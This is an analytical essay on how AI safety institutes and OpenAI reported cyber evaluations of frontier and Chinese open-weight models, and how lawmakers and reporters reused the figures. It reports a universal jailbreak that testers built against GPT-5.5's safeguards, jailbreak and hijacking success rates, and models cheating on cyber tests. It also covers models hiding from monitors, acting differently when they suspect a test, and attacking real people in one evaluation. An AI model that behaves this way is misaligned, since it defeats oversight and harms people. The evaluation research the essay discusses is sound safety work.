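None of the differences is large, and a newer checkpoint, further runs or corrected marking could explain them. The percentages fit 21 expert tasks with five attempts each, for a total of 105 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 70 of these by OpenAI's account and 75 by the later account, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 72. On the range, a model with a true 20% chance of finishing each attempt would finish exactly one of ten attempts 27% of the time, two 30% of the time and three 20% of the time. UK AISI described GPT-5.5's lead of three attempts in 105 as within the margin of error, so "one of the strongest" is a good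 phrase for it.

OpenAI printed the institute's margins of error beside the expert scores, for example 66.7% ± 15.9%. The 2024 posts had no such figures. OpenAI doesn't explain the ± symbol. The margins match a 95% range for 21 tasks, but a reader used to the 2024 technical reports could take them for standard errors, which would be half as large.

OpenAI also said it had given the testers a version close to the one it was about to launch and another that refused fewer requests. CAISI had the same kind of access, and its findings are in the same document. When CAISI's specialists probed GPT-5.5's cyber skills by hand, they saw only "a marginal increase" over an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, although GPT-5.5 beat previous GPT models on CAISI's automated tests. UK AISI found GPT-5.5 to be the strongest model it had tested, within the margin of error. Both findings can be right, because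 CAISI was comparing GPT-5.5 with its predecessors and UK AISI with every model it had tested. CAISI seems to have published nothing of its own on GPT-5.5, so the public has only OpenAI's summary of CAISI's findings.

While testing OpenAI's safeguards, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks. OpenAI then changed its defences several times, but because of a configuration problem in the version it provided, UK AISI "was unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". The Decoder placed the problem in "the deployed version", which would mean that customers had it too, but OpenAI's text doesn't support that.

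Just below, OpenAI writes that its final configuration blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. A hurried reader could easily think that this included the British attack. OpenAI's internal safety group had concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", but the government testers who had broken the earlier version had not confirmed the fix and had no means of delaying the release until they could. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but the companies set the terms of those tests.

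The Decoder inferred from the near tie that Anthropic could have skipped its restricted release of Mythos. The scores are equally consistent with OpenAI having released GPT-5.5 too widely.

### The gap between open and closed models

In July, UK AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyber tasks. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as capable as leading closed models that were 4 to 7 months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

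CAISI describes Chinese models as lagging behind American ones and puts DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. UK AISI also uses the word "lag", but to compare open models with closed ones, and its post never mentions China. The two comparisons overlap heavily because the best open models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American. They would differ on a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI groups with the leading American models and UK AISI would group with the lagging open ones.

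The British division follows from the institute's reason for measuring the gap, which is that defenders who can use the best closed models have some "preparation time" before similar abilities become available in a form that nobody can monitor or withdraw. The American division suits an agency instructed to assess international competition. The British division would be more useful to an official worried about hospital networks.

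The two figures for V4 aren't directly comparable, because CAISI's eight-month figure covers five subjects and comes from trend lines, while UK AISI tested only cyber skills and matched each open model with a closed one of similar ability. Both institutes matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills with those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

UK AISI's headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4:

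| Open model | 70 short cyber tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Similar to Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

Sonnet 4.5 was not at the frontier of cyber ability, and V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, so V4's gap on the range was more than seven months. The headline mentions both models but omits this. The institute calls the range comparison "weaker evidence" because it has few ranges and many short tasks, but the 7 in "4 to 7 months" also comes from the range.

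The claim that the gap has narrowed is harder to check. UK AISI did not publish the internal tests behind the older figure, and the older and newer ranges both include gaps of six to seven months.

The institute's conclusion that defenders have "a short window to prepare" also goes further than its measurement supports. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. How quickly open models caught up with February's frontier is weak evidence of how long they will need to reach April's, and the institute itself writes that the result is "not predictive" of whether they will repeat those jumps. Advice to prepare early is still sensible, but mainly because preparing too soon does little harm, and less because of the figure of four to seven months.

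UK AISI also reported prices, which affect how many attempts an attacker could afford. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra runs would be of limited use if they all stalled at the same step.

### What the institutes found about Kimi K3

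Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, after the model was deployed but before anyone outside the company could download it.

The institutes call the assessment "preliminary" in its title and give specific reasons. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't describe. They may have been concerned that sending private test tasks to someone else's servers could expose them. The institutes also used only one benchmark, ExploitBench, to place K3 on CAISI's capability scale, and they warn that the margin of error is wider than for other models. They still call the result K3's "overall cyber capability", which is too broad a term for a test on 41 flaws in the same piece of browser software.

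On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32%. The exact figures, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, were 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. Treating only the 41 flaws as independent, the standard error of the 44-point gap is at most about

√(0.762 × 0.238 ÷ 40 + 0.322 × 0.678 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.10,

or 10 points. "Significantly below", the phrase the institutes chose, is plainly right.

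K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is about eight points, with a standard error that could be just as large. Here the institutes wrote "above" in their summary, without "significantly", which fits the evidence. GLM-5.2's score had also changed from the 21.4% in CAISI's own report, published six days earlier, and the joint report doesn't mention the change.

The highest level of the benchmark is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any program on the target. K3 reached it on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. These counts are more informative than the percentage scores, because an attacker who gets only halfway to code execution has usually done little more than crash the browser. If K3's true success rate were above about 7%, it would have succeeded on at least one of the 41 flaws more than 95% of the time.

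In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished one of its ten attempts, and without that run its average was about step 15. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in April under the same token limit, so on this measure K3 was roughly level with a closed model five months older. The institutes do not give a lag for K3, but five months would fall within UK AISI's range for the other open models.

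The institutes write that completions of the range "are no longer exclusive to a small set of models", which is odd because they then count four closed models that had completed it, making five with K3. The Decoder, working from the same results, wrote that only a small group could complete it. The institutes probably meant that the group now included a model whose weights would soon be public.

The joint report doesn't name the leading American models. Their scores are averages, and the two best completed the range in six and seven out of ten attempts. UK AISI had ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by name in the spring, so the anonymity seems to reflect CAISI's habit of comparing countries rather than American companies.

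The joint report gives no figures for its finding that K3's defences "did not prevent it from attempting" to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. The finding agrees with CAISI's experience of GLM-5.2, which never refused to build an exploit when the request didn't mention a crime. The institutes did not run a separate safeguard test to measure K3's refusal rate, as they had for Sonnet in 2024. They had also switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full ability. The assessment therefore can't show how much more readily K3 helps an attacker than the customer versions of those models do.

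### "Significantly below" and "capable of autonomously attacking"

The institutes concluded from the single completed run in ten attempts that K3 is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". This is consistent with "significantly below", because one success is enough to show that K3 can carry out such an attack, while the comparison with other models depends on average results.

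In the same sentence, the institutes limit "capable" to cases where someone directs the model to attack and gives it initial access to the network. The test did not include breaking in from outside. They then add that the range has no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for triggering alerts, and that its builders deliberately included an attack path. A real network may have no complete attack path, and each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to catch the attacker.

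K3's reliability is also uncertain. With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%.

In April, the institute's post on Mythos Preview said three completions showed that Anthropic's model was "at least capable" of such attacks, and called the model a step up. By July, the frontier had moved so quickly that the joint report used almost the same wording for Kimi K3, a model it placed well behind the frontier, on the basis of one completion.

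The verbs are less consistent. K3's single completion "indicates" that it is capable, while GPT-5.5's "may indicate" a similar ability, according to OpenAI. OpenAI was paraphrasing and may have softened the judgement of its own product. If it didn't, the institutes described the same evidence more firmly for the Chinese model.

The order of the findings also matters. The bullet points at the top include "significantly below" three times and the average of 17 steps, while the completed run and the conclusion drawn from it appear only near the end. An official deciding whether to warn companies would need the later passage more, because a small firm with poor security is no safer just because another model is better at attacking it.

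### Set beside the joint reports of 2024

Like CAISI's DeepSeek report, the joint report on Kimi K3 puts the comparison between models first and includes nothing like the 2024 disclaimer. The evidence again justifies much of this, since K3 trails on ExploitBench by more than four standard errors.

In other respects, the K3 assessment gives readers less information than the earlier reports on Sonnet and o1. Those technical reports presented each institute's tests separately and gave scores for individual tasks. The K3 assessment is a single web page that refers readers to earlier publications for part of its method. It names "UK AISI / CAISI" as the evaluator throughout, so readers usually can't tell which institute did what. It covers one subject, compared with four in the Sonnet report.

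The 2026 results were more meaningful to officials, who could read which kind of network a model might attack and under what conditions. The 2024 scores came with no indication of what result would be worrying, though the models of that year were too weak at cyber tasks for the institutes to have had much to say about such attacks.

The K3 assessment seems to have stayed preliminary, as UK AISI's blog listed nothing further on the model by late October. UK AISI had said it would test K3 fully once the weights were public, and TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released them under a custom licence. But UK AISI explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. It resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October.

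### Models that suspect a test

Test conditions can affect a score in ways that an error bar doesn't measure. In July, UK AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute asked readers to treat its counts of cheating attempts as "lower-bound estimates", because its monitor could miss some. When a model succeeds by cheating and isn't caught, it looks more skilled than it is.

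A newer difficulty is that a model may behave better when it suspects a test than it otherwise would, so good test results can't replace monitoring its ordinary use. On 2 December, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its pre-release tests, that "several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening". A system is monitorable if an overseer can catch it doing something wrong. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

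In October, after the incident that led to the pause, the institute had given its clearest advice on interpreting results from a model that suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as "important evidence of alignment failures even in the presence of simulation awareness".

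The recommendation covers only bad behaviour. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card illustrates. The testing company Apollo Research found no sign that GPT-5.5 deliberately underperformed when it had a reason to. But in 52% of samples on one of those tests, the model's output included a suspicion that it was being tested, so OpenAI wrote that "interpretation is complicated".

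By the same reasoning, successes on cyber tests are more reliable evidence of a model's ability than failures. Suspecting that a network is simulated can't get a model through its 32 steps, but it could in principle lead the model to stop early. Neither institute suggests that K3 stopped early for this reason.

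## How the reports on Chinese models were used in policy debate

Congressional committees, think tanks and trade reporters used CAISI's reports on Chinese models far more than anyone had used the joint reports of 2024. They repeatedly cited a few figures from the September 2025 release on DeepSeek. They usually copied these correctly but often failed to correctly identify the model CAISI had tested and the American models it had used for comparison.

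### Restrictions older than the report

Much of Washington's action against DeepSeek began before CAISI published anything about it. Confino (2025) reported in Fortune that two House members, Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer, planned a bill in February 2025 to ban the company's app from government devices. They feared that the app would collect users' data, and a report had just linked DeepSeek to a state-backed Chinese telecommunications company. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* covers a broader proposal, apparently from June 2025, to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies except for research and counterterrorism. Neither bill could have been based on the findings CAISI published that September.

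U.S. senators who wrote to Lutnick on 1 August 2025 asked how he planned to use CAISI. They also asked him to identify backdoors in models like R1 and any flow of American data to China's military. CAISI's report, two months later, covered hijacking, jailbreaks and Chinese Communist Party narratives. It did not establish whether the models had backdoors or sent American data to China's military, so it is not evidence for a ban over spying.

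By 2026 some government departments had banned DeepSeek, but American companies were still free to use Chinese models, according to Slashdot's summary of a CNBC story. The committees that cited CAISI most directly were investigating those companies.

### What reporters kept and dropped

Axios put "alarm" in its headline of 3 October 2025 but kept CAISI's qualifiers in the text. It reported that the "12 times" figure was an average, applied to DeepSeek's most secure model, and was relative to "U.S. frontier models". GovConExec's *NIST Review*, by contrast, described "Chinese AI Models" as lagging in its headline, although CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, and changed CAISI's "may pose risks" to "posing risks" in its text.

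MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, repeated most of the figures in the release, with small changes:

| CAISI's finding | MeriTalk's version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| In software and cyber tasks, the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 | The newest DeepSeek model falls 20% behind the best US model | No mention of the subjects, or of "over" |
| Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions | The newest DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely | Wrong model, since the newest was V3.1 |
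| R1-0528 responded to 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, and US models to 8% | The newest model responded to 94% | Wrong model, and no American figure |
| One US model cost 35% less than V3.1 | DeepSeek models cost 35% more | The correct figure is 54% more |

In the first and last rows, MeriTalk reversed the comparison to describe DeepSeek relative to the American model, but kept the same percentage. If the American model solves 20% more tasks, DeepSeek's model solves about 17% fewer (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). CAISI could have prevented both errors by printing the two scores and the two prices.

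Directly below Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates", MeriTalk also quoted a disclaimer that CAISI had included in the full report but left out of its press release. In this successor to the 2024 disclaimer, CAISI denied asserting any model's "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general" and added that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". The denial is difficult to take literally, because the press release states that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in performance, which is a claim of general superiority. CAISI's cyber scores support such a claim for GPT-5 at least. The disclaimer contradicts the report's own tables, so it does not help reporters decide which comparisons are sound.

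MeriTalk's story has no response from DeepSeek.

### "94%" in a letter about another company's model

Congress made its clearest use of the DeepSeek report in a letter of 29 April 2026 to Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China (2026) were investigating American companies that build Chinese models into their products, and Chesky had said publicly that Airbnb relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

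The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote that Chinese models are "by measurable standards, unsafe". Their first piece of evidence was CAISI's finding, which they summarized as showing that "models like DeepSeek R1" complied with 94% of overtly malicious prompts, while comparable American models complied with only 8%. A footnote cites the full evaluation.

The chairmen quoted both of CAISI's figures correctly, including the 8% for American models, which MeriTalk left out. But the 94% applies only to R1-0528, and by writing "models like" the chairmen extended it to a class of models. They also changed CAISI's single "common jailbreaking technique" to "techniques". This change matters more for the 8% than for the 94%, because an attacker who can choose among several techniques would probably get past the American models more often. The chairmen then said that Cisco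 had found a 100% success rate on "the same model", but Cisco published its result in January 2025, before R1-0528 existed.

The chairmen made a larger inference at the end of the paragraph, from DeepSeek to Qwen. They cited research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that politically sensitive terms made DeepSeek's models more likely to write insecure code. They then argued that Qwen, because it is subject to the same Chinese content rules, "introduces identical structural vulnerabilities" into Airbnb's systems. CAISI had published nothing on Qwen. It later found that Chinese models differed widely in how well they resisted hijacking, which is a reason to doubt "identical". Chinese content rules might well affect the code that a model writes about Tibet, but they don't explain why a model agrees to help with malware, and CAISI never tested the cause.

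The jailbreak figure was also less relevant to Airbnb than CAISI's hijacking results, which the chairmen didn't use. A guest who tricks a booking assistant into writing malware embarrasses the company, but he could have got the malware elsewhere. A customer-service agent that reads messages from strangers and can look up bookings is exposed to hijacking.

Their questions to Airbnb were better than their evidence. They asked for any independent security tests Airbnb had run on the model before using it, a sensible request when no government test exists. They also asked whether Airbnb ran each model on its own machines, reached it through the developer's service, or used another company's copy. Hartford, CAISI's most hostile critic, had complained that officials ignored this distinction.

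The chairmen used their own, stronger wording in place of Lutnick's "dangerous and shortsighted", writing that companies adopting these models are "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". They cited the Select Committee's own 2025 report for the claim that Chinese models censor information, although CAISI had measured this censorship in both evaluations it had published by then.

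### "12 times" in a case for absolute risk

In June 2026, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a former State Department adviser, published *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a long assessment of the dangers of Chinese AI. He wrote in the summary that agents built on DeepSeek's models are "12 times more likely" than "their U.S. counterparts" to obey malicious instructions. He left out the words "on average" and "frontier" from CAISI's finding. Omitting "frontier" changes the meaning, because the natural American counterpart of a DeepSeek model is gpt-oss, which also has open weights, and CAISI did not report a 12-fold difference for that comparison.

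Remler then wrote that findings like this one show why governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, "not just how far behind they are". His principle is reasonable, but "12 times" is a poor example of it because it only compares DeepSeek's models with American ones. If the American models' rate halved, the multiple would double to 24 without any change in DeepSeek's models. CAISI's report had absolute figures that would have supported his point better, such as V3.1 sending phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts.

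Remler used the hijacking result more carefully when he answered an objection. Defenders of open-weight models argue that a company running a model on its own computers sends no data to China. Remler accepted this but replied that a local copy of DeepSeek still has the model's ideology and its vulnerability to planted instructions. His reply follows from CAISI's tests, which used local copies.

Remler's chart of scores on the Cybench security puzzles, headed "A Widening Cyber Gap", should be read with caution. For each model, it uses the highest score from any available evaluation. Some of the American scores come from the developers' own documents, and each company tested its model with its own agent. The scores for DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking match CAISI's, and CAISI used one general agent for every model. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the American companies' agents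 got more out of their models. Remler described the different methods in the caption and marked them in a second chart, where he also drew approximate thresholds for what an attacker could do with a model at a given score. CAISI has never published such thresholds, and without them officials can't tell from a Cybench score how much risk a model poses in absolute terms.

### Seven months, eight months, six months

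In May 2026, CAISI wrote that DeepSeek V4 lagged the frontier by about eight months. Two weeks earlier, Yusuf Mahmood had told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese capabilities were "generally considered to be about seven months behind America's". He then argued that Chinese companies had got this close partly through theft, by extracting American technology. In a report published the same month as his testimony, the committee blamed China's "lagging model capabilities" on its weak chip-making equipment, and argued that the United States had not fully exploited this weakness. Neither the testimony nor the report can have drawn on CAISI's estimate, because both came before it.

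The two arguments don't conflict, since theft could narrow a gap that chip shortages keep open. But people who want tighter controls can use almost any estimate of the lag to support their case, taking a long lag as evidence that the controls work and a short one as evidence that they need strengthening. An estimate of eight months instead of seven was unlikely to change anyone's position, which may be why CAISI's figure had so little effect on these documents.

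People who repeated the institutes' estimates mostly left out the limits of the method. CAISI had written about one model, but a Hacker News post linked to its page under a headline about "open models" and added that the gap was widening. The poster may have inferred this from the slopes of CAISI's trend lines, but CAISI did not state in its main sentence whether the gap was widening or narrowing. In July AISI put the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The Decoder used "just four months ago" in its headline, though it gave the full range in the article. The four-month figure applies to GLM-5.2 on short tasks, while DeepSeek V4, which the article also mentions, was further behind on every test.

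In a caption to CAISI's chart of cyber ability, The Decoder wrongly said that a gain of 400 points means a tenfold rise in the probability of solving a task. It means a tenfold rise in the odds. A model that solves half of its tasks would solve about 91% of them after gaining 400 points, whereas a tenfold rise in probability would give an impossible 500%.

Remler objects to basing policy on rankings at all. Such policy, he wrote, "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows". A Chinese model that empties a bank's accounts does the same damage whether or not an American model could have done it faster. He does not discuss how UK AISI used its own estimate to tell defenders roughly how long they have to prepare.

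### Two headlines for Kimi K3

News outlets emphasized different findings from the joint assessment of Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that the model "trails frontier US models by a wide margin" on cyber exploits. TechInformed led with the finding that K3 had taken over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Both stories are accurate but draw on different parts of the institutes' page, so someone who read only The Decoder's story would probably be less worried about the model than someone who read only TechInformed's.

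Both articles were better than their headlines. TechInformed explained that the completed run showed that K3 could finish the path under test conditions, "not how reliably it could attack corporate networks". It also pointed out that the 32 steps are unequal, and that the later ones are longer and more specialised. K3's average of 17 steps is therefore less than half of the work, although The Decoder wrote in a subheading that the model got "halfway".

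The Decoder stated one finding more strongly than the institutes did. The institutes wrote that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, while The Decoder wrote that the model assisted "without pushback". This implies that K3 never refused, but the institutes published no refusal rate.

The Decoder also connected the result to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The argument is that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would gain general skill but little skill at exploits. The Decoder concluded that the test results "support this reading". They are compatible with it, but the institutes tested only cyber skills, so the results don't show whether K3 is weaker there than in other areas, as the theory predicts. A company that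 put little effort into exploit training would also get the same scores.

### The House chairs' report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar published the results of their seven-month investigation in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples, and compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove.

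In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China (2026) credit NIST with identifying a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) as "the most cyber capable open-weight model released to date". The model is GLM-5.3. CAISI published an assessment of its cyber abilities on 17 September, so GLM-5.2 was not the last Chinese model that CAISI assessed publicly on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) quote nearly the same words from CAISI in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic. The chairmen reported the finding accurately, but it dated from September, two months before their foreword, and the field changes quickly.

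The chairmen's conclusion goes beyond CAISI's finding. They wrote that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind the American frontier" in areas such as cybersecurity. CAISI's ranking was among open-weight models, a group that excludes the strongest American models, so it doesn't measure the distance to the frontier. For that, the chairmen relied on "an American frontier AI developer", which had found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. The developer was Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Zhipu's. Its tests may be sound, but readers of the foreword should have been able to see that Anthropic ran them.

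The dates also give the chairmen little support. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and published its analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, almost six months later. Using an index of cyber benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months before (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The lag had hardly changed. It was of little concern when the best models could barely finish a beginner's security puzzle, but a model six months behind could now do more harm. The chairmen do have a point about the word "safely", because Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

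The chairmen's five groups of recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and sharing information about threats. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). CAISI's finding supports some of these proposals much better than others. It directly supports sharing threat information, because defenders need warnings and better software if anyone can download a model that builds exploits. But a model's skill at hacking is not a reason for DoorDash to avoid it, since criminals can download GLM-5.3 whether or not an American company uses it to sort support tickets.

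The relevant risk for a company is that strangers could turn the model against its user, and CAISI's evidence on this is mixed. DeepSeek's models did badly in 2025, while GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models in 2026. A rule based on those results would set a test for every model, Chinese or American. The chairmen can counter with their finding that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is a fair description of backdoors. By that reasoning, however, a good score from CAISI could never clear a Chinese model, so the chairmen have a use for its evaluations on this question only when the results are bad.

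The report also shows how quickly the official account of Chinese AI had changed. In September 2025 Lutnick said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", and CAISI found that its best model cost more to use than an American one. In a July 2026 letter to DoorDash, the chairmen conceded that companies might choose Chinese models for their "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). By November they had found that the United States had no open-weight model to match them on price and performance. The models had improved in the meantime, and in May CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 cheaper on most tests. Still, officials used both the claim that the models were too weak to rely on and the claim that they were too good to resist to discourage American companies from using them.

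Supporters of open weights have mostly defended them on other grounds. On the day of the DoorDash letter, the state-owned newspaper China Daily published *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion piece arguing that such models keep AI from remaining in the hands of a few large companies. That argument is compatible with CAISI's jailbreak figures. Hartford accepted both, but disputed that the figures mean people should avoid the models.

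### Plain wording and trust

Remler makes the fullest case for blunt and early publication. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a national-security risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release, and complains that the first assessments came out weeks or months late, after the technical work was complete. His complaint fits the 2025 reports better than the one on DeepSeek V4, which took about a week. It would also fit the GLM-5.2 report, which CAISI could have released sooner without harm but published nine days after finishing the work.

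CAISI and UK AISI spent seven days evaluating Kimi K3 and in that time could use only one benchmark to place it on CAISI's scale. In 72 hours, they might have produced little more than a ranking, and Remler thinks policymakers already have too many rankings.

CAISI's blunt wording also gave it some political protection. When the White House paused the centre's publications in June 2026, Senator Budd defended them by pointing to the DeepSeek evaluations and what they showed about Chinese and American models. The 2024 reports contained nothing comparable for him to cite. Demand for plain warnings may also grow. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

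People who work with open models argue the other side. Hartford called the DeepSeek report a political hit piece. Lambert and Brand's criticism carries more weight because they checked CAISI's scores against DeepSeek's own before objecting to the software engineering score. Readers like these are the most able to confirm a government test or find its mistakes. If they come to expect a slant, CAISI will have trouble convincing them when it finds a serious problem in a Chinese model.

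These critics objected to some of the release's blunt statements more than others. Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak, a finding the release put bluntly as "94%" against "8%". The statement that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" is not a measurement, and it made the charge that the release was political easy to believe. It wasn't much use to the report's allies either. Garbarino and Moolenaar used CAISI's numbers in their letter to Airbnb but wrote their own descriptions.

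The K3 assessment suggests that a blunt claim can keep its qualifiers when the press repeats it. The institutes wrote that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it and gave it network access. The Decoder and TechInformed both reproduced the claim with all of those conditions. CAISI also qualified its "12 times" sentence, but a writer can drop "on average" and "frontier" without noticing any loss, while "small, weakly defended" is harder to drop because it specifies which networks are in danger.
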